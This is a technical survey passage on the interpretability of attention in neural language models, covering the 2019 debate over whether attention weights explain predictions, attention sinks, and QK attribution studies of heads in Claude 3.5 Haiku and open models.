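In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found clean curves when a model could work out the quantity from the current token, and messier representations when it had to combine information from several positions. This is puzzling because Claude represents character count on a clean curve, even though counting characters also requires adding up information from many tokens. Claude may be better at its task than the smaller models are at theirs, or line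 breaks may be so common in training data that models learn an unusually tidy way to predict them.

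## Whether attention weights explain an output

Attention weights are easy to compute and easy to picture. Software can shade each word of a text according to the weight it received, and the shaded words often look like the reasons for the output. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and the word "waste" is the darkest. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The model gave the word "waste" a large weight.
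2. Words with large weights have large effects on the output, so "waste" had a large effect.
3. The weights therefore explain why the model classified the review as negative.

Each step can fail. The weight belongs to a position, and the vector at that position may carry information from many other words. A position with a large weight can still have little effect on the output. Even if "waste" did have a large effect, the weights don't show how the model used the word or why its attention score was high.

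### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the inference on models that classified film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital records, and on others that answered questions or judged whether one sentence follows from another. None of these were transformers. Most were bidirectional LSTMs, small recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors using weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

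$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the weights had an average correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the effects of deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14.

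Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor deletion gives the true importance of a word, and that irrelevant words may add noise to the rankings. But on nearly every dataset, gradients and deletion agreed with each other much better than the attention weights agreed with deletion. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation between the weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the sports posts. It should not have risen so much if noise were the only problem.

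In its second test, "Attention is not Explanation" changed the attention weights of a trained model and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference, and for one negative film review it changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006. The paper also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but keep the prediction within 0.01. For the same review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasized "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. There were exceptions. When a model had predicted from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such a record are decisive.

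Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors represent. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, removing the largest weight changed the decision and removing the random one did not in about 8–12% of cases. In 84–90% of cases neither removal changed it, even though there were usually ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

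An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the model ignored the erased sentence, because sentences, like attention heads, can be redundant. In their next, more informative experiment, Serrano and Smith erased vectors one after another until the decision changed, starting with either the largest weights or the largest gradients. If the largest weights marked the vectors that the decision depended on, no other order should have needed fewer erasures. But in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. In models without this mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which fits the evidence better than Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

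Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding of weak correlations but objected to the tests with shuffled and adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them, then chosen new ones separately for each text. An average review in their film dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output fixed. Its success is unsurprising and doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

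They proposed four tests of their own. The first checks whether a model needs attention at all by forcing it to give every word the same weight. The second trains the same model from eight random starting points and measures how much the attention weights vary. The weights varied little on short film-review sentences (the SST dataset) but a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those patients.

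For the third test, they trained a complete adversarial model to match the original model's predictions with different weights. With $a$ for the adversary and $b$ for the original, training minimised

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term measures the difference between the predictions, the second measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. This is harder than adjusting each text separately, because one set of parameters has to work for the whole dataset. It still succeeded. On the longer film reviews (IMDb), an adversary's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. The divergence between their weights was 0.405, on a scale from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for no overlap.

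In the fourth test, they gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. Weights that pick out informative words should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
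| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – |

On the two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets from the debate. On the others, the LSTM's weights helped the simple model, while the adversary's weights usually did much worse. The learned weights are therefore not arbitrary, since they mark words that are informative for the task. But because this evidence comes from a second model, it shows, like a successful probe, that the weights contain useful information, but not whether the LSTM's own prediction depended on them.

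Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, offer the best account of why shuffling does so little. The input to the final step of the LSTM classifier can be rewritten as

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\, (\theta \cdot h_t).$$

Since the weights sum to one, the output score is a weighted average of the scores that each position would give on its own. If every position gives the same score, the weights cannot affect the result. Tutek and Šnajder found that many models come close to this, because the recurrent layer spreads the evidence from a few words across the whole text. In one news classifier, a single position gave the right class an average probability of 0.89. They then trained the model with a penalty for moving the hidden state $h_t$ away from its own word's vector. The average fell to 0.62, and shuffling the weights now lowered F1 by 14.6 points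 instead of 3.9. Accuracy with the normal weights hardly changed.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the dispute was about the word "explanation". An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a person and faithful if it matches what the model computes. The word "waste" is a plausible reason to call a review negative, whether or not the model relied on it. If a model gives a wrong answer for a strange reason, a faithful explanation has to report that reason, however implausible it seems.

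Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that if an explanation only has to be plausible, it doesn't matter that other weights lead to the same prediction. If it has to be faithful, they agree with Jain and Wallace that such alternatives are a problem, and they see their own adversarial models as a reason for caution. People who look at a text shaded by attention weight can judge only whether the explanation is plausible, because they can't see whether the prediction would change without the darkly shaded words.

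*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) describes an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues penalised models for attending to words known to be relevant to the task. The models' accuracy hardly changed. Tutek and Šnajder warn that someone could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on biased data.

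Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful weights as those concentrated on the words that a human reader would consider relevant to the decision, which is closer to a definition of plausibility. Their shuffling experiment is a better test of faithfulness than their definition.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tested faithfulness by deleting the top-ranked word and counting how often the decision changed, with more changes indicating a more faithful ranking. They also tried to make attention more faithful by adding a learned score for each word, independent of its context. They averaged the results over five datasets and five kinds of network, one of them built on the transformer BERT. With one common type of attention and the simplest version of their method, the added scores raised the share of changed decisions from 11.7% to 14.0% when words were ranked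 by the product of weight and gradient, but lowered it from 8.4% to 7.3% when words were ranked by weight alone.

### What a weight leaves out

Results for small LSTMs with a single attention layer may not hold for transformers, but recent studies of language models also find large gaps between attention and behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a 2026 study of negative instructions, told a model not to use a particular word. Where the model was most inclined to use the word, average attention to its mention in the instruction was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not it obeyed. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message in a small sample, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. Both studies averaged over heads,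 which could hide a difference in a single head.

One reason for such gaps follows directly from how a head works. Position $j$ contributes the vector $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the head's output, so its contribution depends on the value as well as the weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of this whole vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head attends to two positions and that vectors have two dimensions:

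| Position | Weight | $W_O v_j$ | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | (0.2, 0) | (0.18, 0) | 0.18 |
| "not" | 0.1 | (−3, 4) | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |

The first token has nine times the weight of "not" but contributes a vector little more than a third as long.

Earlier researchers had noticed that many of BERT's heads give large weights to the separator, a token that marks the boundary between passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explain this by showing that the large weights tend to multiply short vectors. Across heads and texts, the weight on the separator had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the length of its transformed value. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and the length typically stayed within about 22% of the average. Accounting for vector length therefore matters most for special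 tokens and punctuation, although BERT also gives shorter vectors to common words in general.

The length of a contribution doesn't show its direction. In the example, suppose the first number in each vector raises the logit of the model's answer and the second has no effect on it. The first token then adds 0.18 to that logit, and "not" subtracts 0.3. Although "not" has the longer contribution, it made the answer less likely. Neither its weight nor that length shows this, because both are always positive.

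Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became more confident in its answer, which would mean that the input had counted against that answer. This happened in 31% of cases for restaurant and business reviews, 28% for news articles and 40% for questions about images. Chance would give 50%, so the weights were better than chance, but not by much on the image questions. Using the length of the contribution as well did not solve the problem. Multiplying the weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. The test somewhat favors gradients, since a gradient estimates how the output responds to a change in the input and the test measures such a response.

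In deeper layers, it is also unclear which word a weight refers to. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position in BERT. After the first layer, the position's own token contributed a median of 30.6%. After the last layer, the median was 10.7%, and at 30% of positions some other token contributed more than the position's own. When a late head attends to the position of "waste", most of the information it receives may therefore come from the rest of the review. A linear map could still identify the original token at 93% of positions in the last layer, so identifying a position's token is a poor guide to what else is stored there.

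Brunner and colleagues also proved that different weights can give exactly the same output. Suppose the values at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In general, this freedom exists when the text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. BERT's heads use 64 dimensions, so it applies to texts of 66 tokens or more. Adding a vector $\tilde{a}$ to a head's weights $a$ leaves the output unchanged if

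$$\sum_j \tilde{a}_j\, W_O v_j = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde{a}_j \ge 0.$$

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that this treats the weights as free numbers, although a model has to compute them from queries and keys, a constraint that can rule out many of the alternatives. A researcher with access to the model can also read the weights it used, so their uniqueness matters less than whether they affected the output. To isolate the part that can affect it, Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that cancels out in the sum. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the peak on the separator, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring lengths. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to one, and *On Explaining with Attention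 Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that turns them back into proportions.

### Attention sinks

Many heads in current language models put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks while trying to run models more efficiently on long texts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that when they let a model keep only recent tokens in memory, its prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four initial tokens as well as the recent ones solved the problem.

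Attention sinks are useful because softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one. A head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a small value vector adds little to the head's output. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token is a natural sink because every later position can attend to it. No other token can change it through attention, since tokens can't attend to later positions.

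That explains where the sink forms, but it can't fully explain why sinks exist. BERT allows attention in both directions and uses the separator in much the same way. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, also have sinks. Their sink can move between steps, but *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that it is consistently the token whose vector has the smallest norm.

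*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and too much averaging would make the positions hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink adds little, which slows the mixing. The paper also found that sinks depend on the model's depth, the length of its context and how developers pack documents together for training.

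*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) examines how attention sinks form by tracing extreme values that often appear at the same tokens. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and MLP layers. The fourth block adds very large values to a few coordinates of these tokens' residual streams, and the values stay there until block 62 cancels them. Before each block, normalisation rescales the stream to a fixed length, which shrinks all the other coordinates to nearly zero. The block therefore receives almost the same vector on every text, and an attention head can easily learn to attend to it.

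In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the sink to an earlier cause. The first token can attend only to itself, while later tokens average over many values, which reduces variance. In their account, a few "super neurons" in the MLP layers greatly amplify this difference in variance, which makes the first token stand out. They created sinks at arbitrary positions by changing which tokens could attend to which, or by amplifying the variance at a chosen token.

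The two accounts differ on whether the amplification is necessary. Li and colleagues describe the sink as a necessary consequence of the amplification. But when Sun and colleagues changed the model's normalisation, the extreme values disappeared and the sinks remained, so extreme values may be only one way to create a sink. Sun and colleagues found that the size of the heads and the range of text lengths in training had more influence. They could also suppress sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, so sinks are not essential to language modelling, though they are useful in some designs.

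Attention sinks make it harder to tell whether a heavily weighted token mattered. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and two later words 0.06 and 0.04. If the first token is deleted and the other tokens' scores stay the same, the two words' weights rise tenfold to 0.6 and 0.4, and the head adds far more to the residual stream than before. A deletion test could therefore make the first token look very important even though it supplied no relevant information. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that removing the start token can badly damage models trained to rely on it, although many of the heads that attend to it seem to be redundant.

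Some researchers think that sinks also store information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes a view that the model stores information in a sink and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals mainly with models that process images and text, cites an argument that sinks encode global information that affects the output. The first token in an ordinary language model can't store information about the rest of the text, because it never receives any. Sinks at later positions, such as parts of an image, could encode global information.

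Newer architectures remove the need for a sink by letting a head do nothing. In 2023, Miller proposed adding a constant $c$ to the denominator of softmax:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{c + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

If all the scores are very low, all the weights can now be close to zero. Another design keeps the ordinary softmax but multiplies the head's output by a gate, which the model computes from the input and can set close to zero.

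Miller's change should make the weights easier to read, because an idle head would have small weights everywhere. A gate should make them harder to read, because the weights of an idle head still sum to one. The head could give a word a weight of 0.9, and the gate could then discard the result. Anyone interpreting a gated head would need to consider the gate as well as the weight and the value.

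## Explaining why an attention head looks where it does

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand", meaning "big". The attribution graph for this prompt has edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Attention heads must have carried information from the word "petit" to the end of the sentence, but the graph doesn't show which heads did this or why they attended to "petit".

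Both gaps arise because attribution graphs freeze the attention weights and add up the effects of every path through the heads. The graphs therefore trace what the heads copied, which depends on their OV circuits, but leave out the QK circuits, which set the weights.

For the antonym prompt, a graph with fixed attention omits a crucial step. When the researchers replaced Claude's antonym features with synonym features in the original experiments, Claude gave a synonym of "petit" instead. So the antonym features matter, but they seem to promote "large" by changing where heads attend, which the graph has no edge for. Freezing attention can even reverse an intervention's effect on Claude's answer, as it did in a case of late refusal.

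### Expanding the attention score

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to QK circuits. Its method, QK attribution, explains a head's attention scores.

Let $i$ be the position that attends (the query side) and $j$ the position it attends to (the key side). A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features:

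$$x_i = \sum_m \alpha_m \phi_m + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n \beta_n \phi_n + b + e_j.$$

Here $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_n$ are the feature activations at the two positions, $b$ is a constant that the autoencoder adds everywhere, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the parts of the stream that it missed. Substituting both sums into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt d} = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_n\, w_{mn} + (\text{terms with } b \text{ or } e), \qquad w_{mn} = \frac{\phi_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, \phi_n}{\sqrt d}.$$

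Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, one from each side. Since the formula includes the errors, the terms add up to the exact score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a similar expansion that separates each term into a number $w_{mn}$ and the activations of the two features. The number $w_{mn}$ depends only on the model's weights, so researchers can calculate it without a prompt. The prompt determines how active the two features are.

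Suppose, with invented numbers, that two features are active at the end of the French prompt and two at "petit". The values of $w_{mn}$ are 0.5 and 0.2 in the first row, and 0.1 and −0.2 in the second:

| Query side | Key side: "adjective" (activation 3) | Key side: "small" (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Opposite" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 |
| "French text" (activation 1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 |

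The score is 3.5, of which 3.0 comes from "opposite" paired with "adjective". Removing the "opposite" feature would lower the score by 3.4, and removing the "adjective" feature would lower it by 3.3. These effects add up to almost twice the score because both include the pair's 3.0, so the score should be attributed to pairs of features. An earlier post, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, similarly argued that studying queries and keys separately would not reveal which keys matter to which queries.

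The terms with $b$ can matter too. When the query side contributes only $b$, the term raises or lowers the score of any position with a certain feature, regardless of the current token, so the head has a standing preference for some kinds of token. When the key side contributes only $b$, the term is the same at every position (leaving normalisation and positional effects aside). It then cancels out in softmax, so it can be large without affecting the attention weights.

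### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attribution explains one head's score for one pair of positions, so researchers first need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues calculate a head loading, which measures how much of an edge in the graph each head carries. If a source feature $s$ at position $j$ has activation $a_s$, and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ has activation $a_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

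$$L_h = a_s\, a_t\, \big(\phi_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, \phi_s\big)\, A_{ij}^h.$$

The part in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight. A head needs both for its loading to be large. The researchers then look up the QK attributions of the heads with the largest loadings.

This calculation is impractical in a graph built from transcoders, because an edge can span many layers and pass through a head in each one. In a model with 10 heads per layer, a signal that crosses five layers can go through any one head or none at each layer, so it has 11⁵ = 161,051 possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each edge passes through at most one layer of heads.

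Without transcoders, however, the researchers again have to trace effects through the nonlinear MLP layers. They approximate them with gradients and warn that the results may be uninterpretable or hold only near the prompt being studied. They accepted this drawback because their two alternatives, which add sparse features for the attention layers, accumulated so much error across layers that error nodes dominated the graph.

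### Induction, antonyms and multiple choice

Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers call this induction, where the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what came next. The frozen graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but this shows little more than that the name appeared earlier.

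Kamath and colleagues found two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match query-side features for first names with key-side features for titles such as "Mr." or "Aunt". These heads copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt", so "Sally" carries a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

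To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the QK circuits of the heads with high loadings. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The OV circuits still had the original information to copy, so the change in the answer had to come from a change in attention.

However, the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect the cause is self-repair, in which later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to produce the same effect. This supports their explanation, but it also means no single head is responsible for the behaviour.

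A single score can also have several independent causes. When the model continues "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", query-side "Mary" features match key-side features for "token after Mary". Separately, query-side and key-side features for "name of an aunt or uncle" match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, since they saw several other kinds of interaction.

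In the French antonym example, the researchers found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". These heads' scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side, among others. The researchers conclude that Claude mixes at least two mechanisms. When they inhibited the "opposite" features, Claude became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict "petit" or similar words such as "faible" ("weak"). Inhibiting the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

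Earlier independent work had found evidence for the other half of this mechanism. The post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examined the OV circuits of models of various sizes and architectures and found heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "true" to "false". Examining OV circuits alone can't show when a head will apply such a mapping. For Claude, the QK attributions suggest that "opposite" features at the end of the prompt direct the head to the adjective.

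The third case is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude answers "B". The frozen graph links the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer but doesn't show how Claude selected that option. Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible attend to positions with "correct answer" features. Part of this preference comes from the constant $b$ on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. The preference is stronger when query-side features indicate that Claude is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

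They tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and they report that the experiments confirmed it. They could not fully explain how Claude marks 1945 as correct. In the graph, features for 1945 appear to combine with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

When the researchers asked Claude a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and promoted "Yes". When they changed the colour to "red", a different set attended between the same positions and promoted "No". They call these concordance and discordance heads, because the first set responds when the two words fit together and the second when they clash. This was the most surprising result, because the researchers had expected Claude to work out the colour of a banana and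 compare it with the stated one, and they found no clear evidence that it did.

The features at "banana" were too similar across the two prompts to explain the opposite answers. The prompts differed in which heads carried the edge, which a frozen graph doesn't show because it adds all the heads together. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed Claude's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18 + 5 = 23" from "18 + 6 = 23". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" took stronger steering, and the researchers suggest that an answer may have to pass several checks to count as correct but fail only one to count as wrong. They also note that other groups have found consistency-checking heads in open models.

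These examples convincingly show that QK attribution can find mechanisms that frozen graphs miss. But each relies on one prompt or a few variants of it, and the researchers named each head after what it did on that prompt. They don't expect those names to describe everything the heads do.

### The same heads on other text

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem directly, using a tool of the same name for viewing one attention head across a large and varied dataset. The tool shows where the head attends, calculates QK attributions for any pair of tokens, and plots the head's queries, keys and outputs to reveal whether they form separate groups.

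Induction heads were easier to explain than other heads. One of them attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the newline after "dream". QK attribution pairs a query-side feature for the vowel sound with a key-side feature for a newline after that sound. The OV circuit then copies the newline. The head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its QK circuit, which matches sounds instead of words.

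Another head had appeared in the study of how Claude places line breaks, where it helped to measure the width of a line. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does three jobs:

- It attends from a newline to a previous newline, which is the behaviour they already knew about.
- It connects the two parts of a year. Claude's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
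- It connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

These behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined. The head is a clear example of polysemanticity, so an explanation based only on line breaks would have been correct for that task but misleading about the head as a whole.

Even in this case, the researchers knew what the head does but not exactly when it does it. QK attributions for individual years suggested that the head connects the parts of any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had shown this cutoff.

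The multiple-choice head was harder to interpret. None of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and its activity formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. The head was also active when Claude labeled the sentiment of a text and when Claude wrote dialogue between two speakers. In each case, key-side features marked some content as relevant, query-side features indicated that Claude was about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copied the content.

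Luger and colleagues think the head does one general job, which is to help Claude repeat earlier content by identifying what Claude is about to mention. As evidence, they found that the "correct answer" feature and other features for relevant content point in nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but that the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them as similar. However, they checked only a handful of examples and admit that they lack a description precise enough to test. Almost any example could be made to fit a description as loose as "relevant content", so the head may still have several jobs.

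The last of the four heads seems to suppress attention between things that belong together. The researchers generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that they are all in one country, although one is in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The figure would be about 20% by chance.

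The head's weights help explain this result. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, the average is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for a country and foreign cities. A negative similarity lowers the attention score, so the head attends to the foreign city largely because it suppresses attention to the country's own cities.

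On real text, this explanation covers only part of what the head does. Some of the examples that activate it have nothing to do with places, and in others the head attends between places in the same region. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The words alone don't reveal the connection, but QK attribution found a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had copied this feature there from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

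The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected from suppression. But when they substituted each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was only 0.27. A mismatch between countries is therefore not enough to explain the original weight, and something more specific to Ivory Coast must contribute.

The public release of HeadVis covers all the heads of the open model Gemma 3 1B and some of the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It leaves out two functions that the researchers used to study the suppression head, one for entering new sentences and one for finding the heads that connect a given pair of tokens. Anyone who wants to repeat the analysis on an open model will have to add these functions.

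### Competition, position and inhibition

QK attribution explains one score at a time, so it misses the competition between positions in softmax. Suppose position A has a score of 5, B has 2 and C has 0. B then gets a weight of about 0.05. If A is missing from the text, B's weight rises to 0.88, although its score and QK attributions haven't changed. A head can therefore follow the rule "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B" without any feature that represents the rule. Luger and colleagues say their method can't detect such rules, and they don't know how common these rules are.

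In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this competition in GPT-2 small. They also expanded attention scores into pairs of features, which they used to write simple rules. In one rule, an output feature becomes active when "://" is followed later in the text by "com", as in a web address. But if the text also contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature.

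Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading examples that activate it. This method is poorly suited to finding a distractor like "twitter", which has its greatest effect in examples where the feature is inactive. To test whether distractors compete for attention, Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that contained the right pattern. The more copies they added, the lower the feature's activation. The paper's estimates of the share of features with a distractor range from over a quarter to a majority, so distractors seem to be common, but the exact share is uncertain.

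The rules worked fairly well, and about 100 of them were enough to describe a majority of the features. But the test was easy, because the rules only had to separate texts that activated a feature most strongly from random texts that did not activate it at all. The rules were less accurate in later layers. They also rely on the assumption that the feature that attracts attention to a token is the one the head copies from it, which Friedman and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

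Kamath and colleagues can calculate both positive and negative terms for every position in the text. But they have no automatic way to pick out the negative terms that matter, so they have to look for them by hand. A researcher who reads only the largest attributions for the position that received the most attention will miss inhibition at the other positions.

Another gap in the explanation is position. Many models use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on where the tokens are. The rotation affects the attention score, but the features don't include it because it isn't part of the residual stream. Position could matter if a text mentioned Aunt Sally and later Aunt Mary, since a good continuation might depend on which aunt was mentioned last. Kamath and colleagues left the question of how position affects their induction example for future work.

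### Other ways of taking the score apart

QK attribution is only as good as the features it starts from. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without an autoencoder. They choose a property, such as belonging to a category, and collect many queries $q$. For each query, they take a key $k_+$ from a token that has the property the query calls for and a key $k_-$ from one that doesn't. They then calculate

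$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\, k_-^\top\big].$$

If the two kinds of token are otherwise alike, what they share cancels out, and $\Delta C$ contains only the interaction due to the property. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then finds the directions involved and how many there are.

Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, needed only one dimension. When they swapped this part of the keys between, for example, a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved with it, far more than when they swapped random dimensions. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads also use information that the method didn't capture.

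They also gave the model prompts about nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a particular object. Some heads find the box by the object's name, which took up nine or ten dimensions, and by its place in the order, which took up two or three. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to another box. The method also measures how much of an attention score the two parts leave unexplained. In one example, part of the score favoured a wrong box, an error that would be hard to notice in the final attention weights.

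Lee and colleagues' method works only if researchers know which property to look for. It can show that a head uses the order of the boxes because the researchers thought of order beforehand. QK attribution might have found this without that guess, but only if the autoencoder had learned suitable features. The choice between testing a guess and tracing a graph involves the same trade-off.

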